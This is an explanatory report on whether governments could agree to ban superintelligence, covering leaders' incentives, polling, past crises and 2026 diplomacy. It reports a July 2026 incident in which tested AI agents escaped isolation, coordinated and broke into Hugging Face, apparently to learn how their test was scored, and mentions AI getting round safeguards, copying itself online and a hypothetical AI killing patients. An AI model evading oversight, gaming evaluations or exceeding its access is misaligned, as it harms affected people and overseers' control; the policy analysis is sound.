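To explain why superintelligence is dangerous, campaigners have to say that it could outthink every army, but that claim could also make a president want one. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build up a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would use the lead that way.

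Understanding the danger could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival's data centres to prevent it. A leader who took it seriously and saw a rival's AI improving rapidly might risk nuclear war to stop it. Persuading one government without giving it a way to make a deal with its rival could therefore be worse than persuading neither.

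### Whether a shared danger would unite rivals

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) makes the opposing historical argument that a shared danger can turn rivals into partners. Athens and Sparta competed to dominate Greece but fought Persia together. Spain and Venice allied against the Ottoman Empire in 1571. Britain and France were allies in the Crimean War 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars ended, as were Russia and Japan in the First World War nine years after fighting each other. The capitalist democracies allied with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. More recently, the United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq.

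These cases show that deep distrust does not rule out cooperation. But the leaders usually cooperated against an enemy that had already attacked. Stalin made a pact with Hitler in 1939 and joined the Allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek agreed to stop fighting the Communists after one of his own generals helped kidnap him. If leaders wait for comparable proof that superintelligence is dangerous, they might act too late.

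The Allies in the Second World War also built more weapons, whereas a ban would require countries to give one up. The United States and Britain developed the atomic bomb during the war and tried to hide it from the Soviet Union, their ally. MIRI acknowledges that the danger from superintelligence is not yet clear and is not external in the way a hostile state is, but expects it to become clearer.

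MIRI's version of the argument doesn't require every leader to be convinced. It describes a plausible world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In the two-country game, a leader who put the risk at 90% could keep the ban with almost no trust in the other country, while one who put it at 20% would need a good deal of reassurance. Inspections would then serve mainly to reassure the less frightened government.

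Yudkowsky and Soares would also pressure leaders who were not convinced. They write that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all said they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed probably would not test them. This might deter a smaller country, but it would not work if the unconvinced leader ran the United States or China.

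### How warnings reach a head of government

A head of government has little time to study AI and learns about it mostly from other people. Advisers decide which papers and visitors the leader sees. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt only after about two months, when Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, presented it in person. In July 1945, Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender, but it never reached him. Truman had been vice president for almost three months without learning what the Manhattan Project was.

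Intelligence agencies brief leaders regularly, but they mainly study foreign governments. An agency is more likely to look into how many chips China has than whether anyone could control the AI China builds with them. It could also find out whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, which an American president would need to know before trusting a ban. If nobody asks for that information, the president may hear only about the AI race with China.

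Company executives have the best technical information, but they also have a financial interest in how leaders use it. Rendall and colleagues argue that much of the American talk of a race with China comes from technology companies, and compare it with past cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated foreign threats. They do not see China publicly acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that shortly after the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

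Scientific panels are more independent, but their reports are long and careful, and a leader will probably see only a summary. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is written for policymakers, yet even they may pass on little more than its conclusion that experts disagree. That conclusion is true, but it leaves out whether the experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 1% or from 1% to 50%, and those two ranges would lead to very different decisions in the two-country game.

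Politicians and engineers may also each expect the other to deal with the problem. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that policymakers in Washington often tell them the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry say regulation will fix the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew. An AI policy adviser told them in June 2025 that Congress generally did not believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence.

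### What Trump has said about the danger

By September 2026, lack of information was no longer the main obstacle in Washington. The heads of several AI companies had publicly asked for a slowdown, and a former Anthropic safety researcher had warned of human extinction. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for AI safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

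A week later Trump said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares could take the remark about robots as evidence that he had not understood their argument, which does not depend on robots. But his statements also fit a leader who has heard the argument, thinks catastrophe unlikely and cares most about beating China.

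Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe. An American president who feared superintelligence might still sound confident, to reassure investors or to avoid looking desperate for a deal. This is also a problem for a ban, because a Chinese leader who saw only those statements would have little reason to think the president would comply with it.

### Whether voters could persuade them

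Voters could give a leader a reason to act even if the scientific argument did not. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

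Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another poll released that month, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. None of these answers shows support for a ban. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a slower pace, and independent safety standards are closer to licensing than to a ban. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself, and a government could respond to that worry by policing misuse.

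Support for stopping is higher when the question includes a condition for starting again. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. Respondents did not have to weigh that pause against lower growth, foreign inspectors or the risk that China would keep developing AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten still chose careful development, but neither option involved stopping.

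Many people who expect a catastrophe from AI don't vote on the issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but more than nine in ten of that group did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters did (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The poll came before the July break-in at Hugging Face and the executives' warnings, so AI may matter more to voters now. In a late September poll, 71% said they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026), although a candidate could satisfy most of them without supporting a ban.

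Concern that AI will end humanity has also risen among American liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, 61% and 44% were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A Republican president therefore faces little new pressure from his own supporters, though the AP-NORC poll shows that more than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

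Chinese citizens cannot vote their president out, so elections could put this pressure on only one of the two governments that matter most. Strong public support in the United States could still help reassure China, because an American president who broke a popular ban would have to answer to voters. But it would do less to reassure the United States about China, and in the two-country game each leader has to trust the other.

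## How fast governments have acted in past emergencies

After a shock, governments often do within weeks what had seemed impossible. In February 2020, hardly anyone in British politics was proposing a national stay-at-home order, but the government had imposed one by the end of March. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence conclude that governments' present inaction is weak evidence about what they would do after a frightening event.

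Governments' inaction today may be only weak evidence about whether they would ban superintelligence after a big enough shock. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate that they would. Governments that would act after a shock have, say, a 90% chance of being inactive now, while governments that would never act are certain to be inactive. Seeing no action should then lower the observer's estimate only to about 28%. But this calculation doesn't justify starting from 30%. A better starting estimate would come from the record of past shocks, including those after which governments did little.

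### Four shocks that led to binding rules

| Shock | First decision | Binding rule | Entry into force | Time from shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) declares COVID-19 an international emergency, January 30, 2020 | British government announces a lockdown, March 23 | Lockdown regulations for England, March 26 | March 26, 2020 | 8 weeks |
| Lehman Brothers bank fails, September 15, 2008 | US Treasury sends Congress a rescue plan, September 20 | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, October 3 | October 3, 2008 | 18 days |
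| Chernobyl reactor explodes, April 26, 1986 | Board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, orders draft treaties, May 21 | Two conventions on nuclear accidents, September 26 | October 27, 1986, and February 26, 1987 | 6 and 10 months |
| Scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calls for a treaty conference, May 23 | Montreal Protocol, September 16, 1987 | January 1, 1989 | More than 3½ years |

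British ministers could turn an announcement into law in three days because a 1984 public health law already let them make the regulations. MPs did not vote on them until May. Other governments also acted abruptly, and India gave its people about four hours' notice of its lockdown. But each country decided alone, and their policies ranged from mostly voluntary measures in Sweden to mandatory quarantines in China. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call the global response improvised. The World Health Assembly did not adopt a pandemic agreement until 2025, and they note that the agreement's guidance on matters such as fair access to vaccines is either missing or non-binding.

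The American bank rescue was faster still, although it nearly failed. The House rejected it on September 29, 2008, share prices plunged, and four days later Congress passed a revised version. The law let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to stop a collapse that was already under way. Rules to prevent another collapse took much longer. The main American reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, became law in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. A ban on superintelligence would also be a preventive rule.

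The Chernobyl conventions are the best evidence that rival powers can agree quickly. Experts from 62 countries met on July 21, 1986, and had both texts ready by August 15, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed as soon as the agency adopted them. But the drafters had a head start, because the agency had been planning for emergency assistance since 1959 and had issued guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on sharing information and help, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*.

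The conventions also required little of countries. One obliges a country to warn others about a nuclear accident, but only if radiation is likely to cross a border and affect safety there. The other sets out how countries can ask for help. Delegates put off proposals to cover nuclear weapons and smaller accidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, called the warning agreement "the common denominator that was achievable today" and said there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power". The warning agreement could take effect once any three countries had consented. A ban on superintelligence that took effect on those terms would achieve nothing unless the countries with frontier developers joined.

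The Montreal Protocol comes closest to a ban on a technology, and it took the longest. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were harming the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*. By then countries had adopted the Vienna Convention, which let UNEP start negotiating limits, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. UNEP could therefore call a conference in the same month that scientists reported the hole, going by the date of the call in the final act of UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

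Supporters of a ban can take some encouragement from the treaty on CFCs. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* describes how governments moved towards regulation while people still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole. But the treaty's first version required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Governments tightened the limits as substitutes became available, and the worldwide phase-out finished only in 2010, 36 years after the first warning.

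The two fastest decisions in the table were national measures against harm that was already happening. The international agreements took months or years, and the quicker ones did not restrict any industry. A ban on superintelligence would be international and preventive, and it would restrict some of the world's richest companies. Governments act suddenly fairly often, but in none of these cases did they suddenly agree to anything like such a ban.

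### Two shocks that did not lead to a ban

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was an unusually visible shock. Five months later, in January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to work towards eliminating atomic weapons. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

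The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons and destroy existing bombs before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto. On December 30 the commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. Talks continued without success, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

*Warning shots*, an August 2026 essay, uses this history to argue that leaders can recognise a mortal danger without a disaster. It says both powers at least professed to want complete nuclear disarmament and "just didn't agree on the details". But the plan failed because of those details, which included who would disarm first and who could punish a cheat. MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence would avoid both disputes, because neither the United States nor China yet has a superintelligence to give up, and each would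 keep a veto.

The other failure concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them deadlier or more contagious. American officials were already worried in early 2012, when they asked the virologist Michael Imperiale to read two unpublished papers about making a lethal bird flu spread among humans, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Governments did not ban the research worldwide even after COVID-19 killed millions of people and scientists could not rule out that it had come from a laboratory.

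The United States released a new policy framework for gain-of-function research in May 2024, as The New Atlantis reports in *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, and President Trump restricted the research by executive order the next year. In *Caring, the problem within*, an essay for a group that campaigns against such research, Wain-Hobson says the United States took 13 years to act and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed.

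Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treats banning gain-of-function research as a practice run for AI. Few scientists do this research and no large industry depends on it, so it should be far easier to ban than superintelligence. One reader replied with cases where governments had acted sensibly, or at least strongly, such as fixing computers before the year 2000, tracking asteroids and helping to secure former Soviet weapons. These cases show that governments can deal with unfamiliar dangers, but none required them to shut down a profitable business. Another reader pointed out that a government may handle a hard problem well and an easier one badly, which is a good reason not to rely on a single case.

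COVID-19 was also an unclear signal because nobody has established where the virus came from, so people could blame laboratories, animal markets or a foreign government. A disaster that investigators could trace to an AI system would put more pressure on its developer.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon's work helps explain why some shocks change policy and others do not. He argued in 1984 that problems, proposals and politics usually develop separately. A policy window opens when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and the political mood is favourable at the same time. Advocates then have to bring the three together before the window closes. For gain-of-function research in the United States, the problem and the proposals had existed for years, but the political mood changed only with a new government.

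A focusing event is a sudden, rare and highly visible harm that can open a window. It draws in people who had ignored the issue, exposes hidden risks and weakens those who would normally block a change. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the opportunity passes once attention moves on, the old interests recover or another crisis begins. They compare the financial crisis and COVID-19 with WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. They conclude that four things determine how much governments achieve:

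- whether people see the event as a shared danger instead of an isolated failure
- whether somebody has recognised authority to act
- whether laws or institutions already exist through which to act
- whether the main parties have enough common interest to sustain the reform

The financial crisis met all four conditions, because every major economy was losing money and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. COVID-19 did enormous harm, but governments blamed each other, competed for vaccines and had only a weak WHO to coordinate them. After WannaCry, Britain reorganised how it handled cyberattacks, but few new international rules followed because no institution was responsible for making them.

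Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules for AI may be possible only after a crisis, so they recommend preparing for one. Governments could draft agreements in advance, ready to sign. The United States, for example, led the drafting of limits on HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before other countries were ready to adopt them in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend creating emergency channels between governments and giving AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis. They call this approach second best to agreeing before anyone is hurt.

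Their evidence cannot show how often a shock leads to action, because they examined three famous crises, all of which produced some response. They also count any lasting system of rules as progress, but an AI crisis could lead to reforms like the banking ones, with more reporting and closer supervision, that still leave companies free to build superintelligence.

### How a superintelligence ban compares with the fast cases

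The fast cases shared several advantages, although none of them had every one. A ban on superintelligence would have some of these advantages today.

| Advantage | Example | Position of a superintelligence ban | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Full hospitals in 2020, failing banks in 2008 | AI incidents have done limited damage, and the main danger is still a forecast | Weak |
| A ready plan | The IAEA's guidelines before Chernobyl | Detailed drafts exist, but neither the United States nor China has adopted one | Partial |
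| An existing institution | Central banks, the IAEA | Some governments can test AI models, but no international body can inspect or stop development | Weak |
| Few necessary parties | One national legislature for the bank rescue | The United States and China could begin, but they are rivals | Partial |
| Affordable substitutes | Replacements for CFCs | Existing models and narrow tools could do some of the work, but not all that developers hope for | Partial |

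MIRI's draft agreement is detailed enough to give negotiators a start, and the British bill could serve as a model for national laws. But governments would need to do more than sign an agreement. The research on how to check compliance is unfinished, which lowers the score for a ready plan.

China may have the better base for responding to an AI emergency at home. Its emergency management system already covers natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics, and a national standards committee has begun to adapt it for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. Such a system could help officials contain an incident inside China, but verifying a ban in two rival countries would require a different institution.

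Most governments would probably struggle even with the domestic part. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis and tested 13 of them against a range of scenarios. They judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not do what was needed in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis, but loss of control was harder. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, and lacking just one could ruin the response. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, at most two per capability, and describe the results as illustrative.

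Governments can also prepare for the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A treaty written to control large training runs might likewise be of little use if the crisis came from thousands of copies of an existing model.

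Affordable substitutes made the Montreal Protocol easier to accept, but the lockdowns had none. People put up with the lockdowns because the danger was immediate and they expected the restrictions to end. After an AI disaster, governments might therefore find it much easier to order a pause of a few months than to ban superintelligence indefinitely. A pause would give them time to negotiate, but the public would be less frightened by the time they had to decide whether to extend it.

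### The debate about AI warning shots

Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, a harmful or alarming incident that falls short of catastrophe but persuades governments to act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares think one might help if people in governments around the world already had a plan. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq. Some American officials had wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the September 11 attacks and used the attacks as an opportunity, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Politicians could likewise respond to a small AI disaster by banning superintelligence, even if the AI involved was far from superintelligent.

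This example should also worry supporters of a ban, because it shows that people with a plan can use a shock to do something that doesn't address its cause. Groups with other plans for AI, such as a government-backed project to build it before China does, could use the same disaster to argue for racing faster.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets out eight tests for whether an incident would lead to an effective response. The incident must be likely, and it must happen while governments can still prevent the worst. It must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result, and a suitable policy must be ready.

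A pandemic created with AI would be shocking enough to make governments act, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Governments might also want better AI to develop vaccines and detect the next outbreak. A military success with AI would probably make other armies want it. Cyberattacks are easier to connect to AI, but people may get used to them or conclude that they need AI for defence. How much an attack disrupts ordinary life seems to matter more than how sophisticated it is. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused panic buying and the White House got involved. A 2015 attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

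*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concludes that warning shots may never lead to the right response. That is plausible, but the paper leaves the most relevant case, an AI system escaping human control by itself, for later research. Such an event would be easier to blame on AI and harder to use as an argument for building more AI.

People could still explain away a deadly AI incident. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay by the campaigner Holly Elmore, imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore argues that people need to understand the danger beforehand to recognise such an event as a warning. In a comment quoted below the essay,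 the writer Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". For example, people can disagree about whether a system's failed attempt to deceive someone shows a dangerous tendency or a minor bug that engineers can fix.

The public might be less confused than in Elmore's example, since thousands of similar deaths in many hospitals would attract intense scrutiny. Gwern's point is stronger for near misses, in which nobody dies and the developer quickly changes the system.

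#### Whether fear would slow a race

A shock that frightened every government might still not stop them from racing to build artificial general intelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this race and predicts that a warning shot would have little effect unless it changed what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. The shock could even speed up the race if each side thinks its own project is safer than its rival's.

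The two-country game helps explain this. At a 20% risk, a country whose rival is already racing expects −16 points if it joins the race and −28 if it stays out. If a shock makes leaders think a catastrophe would be ten times worse, those scores fall to −196 and −208. Joining is still 12 points better, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way. A leader who thinks their own project carries a 10% risk and the rival's 30% has even more reason to race after the shock, since winning would now prevent a larger expected loss.

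But the result is very different if the rival might stop. In the same game, a leader originally needed to be 75% sure that the other country would keep a ban, but needs to be only about 6% sure if the catastrophe is ten times worse. A shock could therefore make a ban much easier to agree on if each government could quickly and credibly show the other that it was stopping. Governments therefore have a good reason to set up emergency channels and begin work on inspections before a crisis.

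#### Whether the shock would come in time

The most convincing warnings may also come last. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suspects that a really strong warning would involve an AI that can copy itself and survive on the open internet, and that by then it might be too late to regain control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. In their view, any useful warning has to come from a weaker system, whose failures are easier to dismiss.

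Governments could also lose the ability to impose a ban before anything alarming happened. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the spread of AI chips, continued improvements in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the likely causes. The point of no return may be impossible to recognise, so Barnett recommends measures that would cost relatively little now and keep a later halt possible. These measures would appeal even to a government that expects never to need a ban, if it thinks it might change its mind.

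*Warning shots* is more hopeful. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, it expects leaders to act out of fear for their own lives, and it points out that when politicians waited for a disaster before acting on other dangers, those dangers did not clearly threaten them personally. It adds that concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, without mass deaths. One reader doubted that logic alone would persuade most people and suggested using vivid fictional scenarios instead of waiting for a real disaster. But leaders who dismiss experts' warnings as exaggerated could dismiss fiction even more easily.

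## What governments did after the AI break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", so the months that followed are an early test of whether such an incident leads governments to act.

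It is hard to say how much of any government response the break-in caused, because there were other warnings. AI agents also attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Breese recounts. In September the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown. Governments also had occasions to act, since world leaders were due at the UN General Assembly that month and Trump was about to host China's president, Xi Jinping. A weak response would be more informative than a strong one, because governments had more warnings and more occasions to act than a single incident would normally give them.

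### A week at the United Nations

On Monday, September 21, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The panel can advise governments but cannot require anything of them.

The same day, leaders from Norway, Finland and 18 other countries issued a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It mentions AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, so the break-in and incidents like it were clearly on the signatories' minds. They asked for three things:

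- Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The Call is not binding. It addresses its demand for mandatory testing to companies, which could drop a self-imposed test unless a law required it. Under the third demand, states would meet if a model crossed a threshold, but they would still have to decide whether to stop anything. Even so, an institution that set standards and helped with verification could do some of the work of the technical body in MIRI's draft agreement.

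Published counts of the signatories differ. The first list has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026). They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

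Few of the 21 have a frontier developer of their own, so most were using the Call to ask others to be more careful. But foreign developers do have customers in these countries. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, responded that every country should license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement and shut out of its market any company that failed basic safety requirements. The Call did not commit its signatories to any of these measures. Shutting a Californian company out of Germany and Canada would not stop it from training a model in Texas, but it would cost the company money and would not require agreement from Washington or Beijing.

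On Tuesday the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell speech. The same day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

On Wednesday, France convened the Security Council to discuss AI. The council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity, and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in, spoke by video link.

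Amodei's requests were more specific than Altman's. He wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Both men also wanted to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. If countries did all this, companies could still develop more capable models as long as they met the standards.

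The governments disagreed about whether to make rules at all, and about who should make them:

- **Britain** agreed with the executives that companies could not be left to prevent a disaster by themselves. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards.
- **France** compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said that the international community must now regulate AI.
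- **The United States** opposed both a pause and new global institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason for either, and offered allies a share in the technology's benefits.
- **China** objected to rules made by a bloc. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" that would force countries to take sides, and called on governments to promote open-source models.

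Fu's objection might not apply to a treaty in which China had an equal say, as it would under MIRI's draft. His support for open-source AI is a more serious obstacle to a ban, because governments cannot recall published weights. China would also have a lot to lose by giving up open release, because its companies make the best open-weight models.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

Xi arrived in Washington that Wednesday for a three-day state visit. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They set no limits on AI development. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors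 usually act after somebody has broken a law, so relying on them would do little to stop a dangerous system that no law forbids. Xi said publicly that AI should remain under human control.

The American terminology can mislead anyone following the debate about a ban. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI. Xinhua announced them as a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The talks were therefore not about AI that far exceeds human ability, or at least not only about that. Trump may also have meant AI in general when he told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

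The channel could still prevent a war. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped during a test and began disabling American hospitals, a quick warning from Beijing could persuade Washington that this was an accident and help American engineers respond. Beijing would not have to close the laboratory or stop the next test. It might even hesitate to send the warning, which would reveal what its models could do and how badly its engineers had contained them.

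Berkowitz found the agreement unclear about which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during the September round of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel. Including AI in the trade talks put it on the agenda of officials who were already meeting regularly, but it could also lead them to exchange safety measures for lower tariffs or access to semiconductors.

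The channel resembles one part of the second stage in Scher and colleagues' six-stage route to a ban. That stage also includes confidential reports and notices of large training runs, neither of which appeared in the summit announcements.

Some analysts thought even this was useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

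### The Paris declaration

France was not among the Call's first signatories, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted, but seven weeks later it brought governments and companies together in Paris. Six countries signed the resulting declaration on November 9, according to the first list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, has nine: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Five of them had also signed the Call, so at least 24 countries had by then endorsed at least one of the two texts. Britain, France and Japan were among the new signatories, and the main countries still missing were the United States, China and India.

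Several companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Neither list includes any Chinese company or Google, although the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed Amodei's proposal to slow down.

The companies promised, among other things, to have ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is relevant to the July break-in because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and many safety rules don't apply until a company releases a model to the public. A company that kept this promise would be better able to end such an attack if it noticed in time and the agents had not copied themselves elsewhere.

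Other parts of the text are softer:

- Signatories will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise means little in a country without such standards.
- Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Governments will offer secure channels for whistleblowers, but they only recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage.
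- On incidents, the signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The last of these is weaker than the Call's proposal that UN members explore an international institution, though the declaration attracted more of the countries that matter in AI. The wording became slightly stronger overnight. The Canadian version calls for immediate results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds verification.

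*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement. The complaint is fair, since the declaration sets no penalties or deadlines. A voluntary public promise can still be useful later, because a regulator or court may ask why a company did not keep it.

### Britain and California

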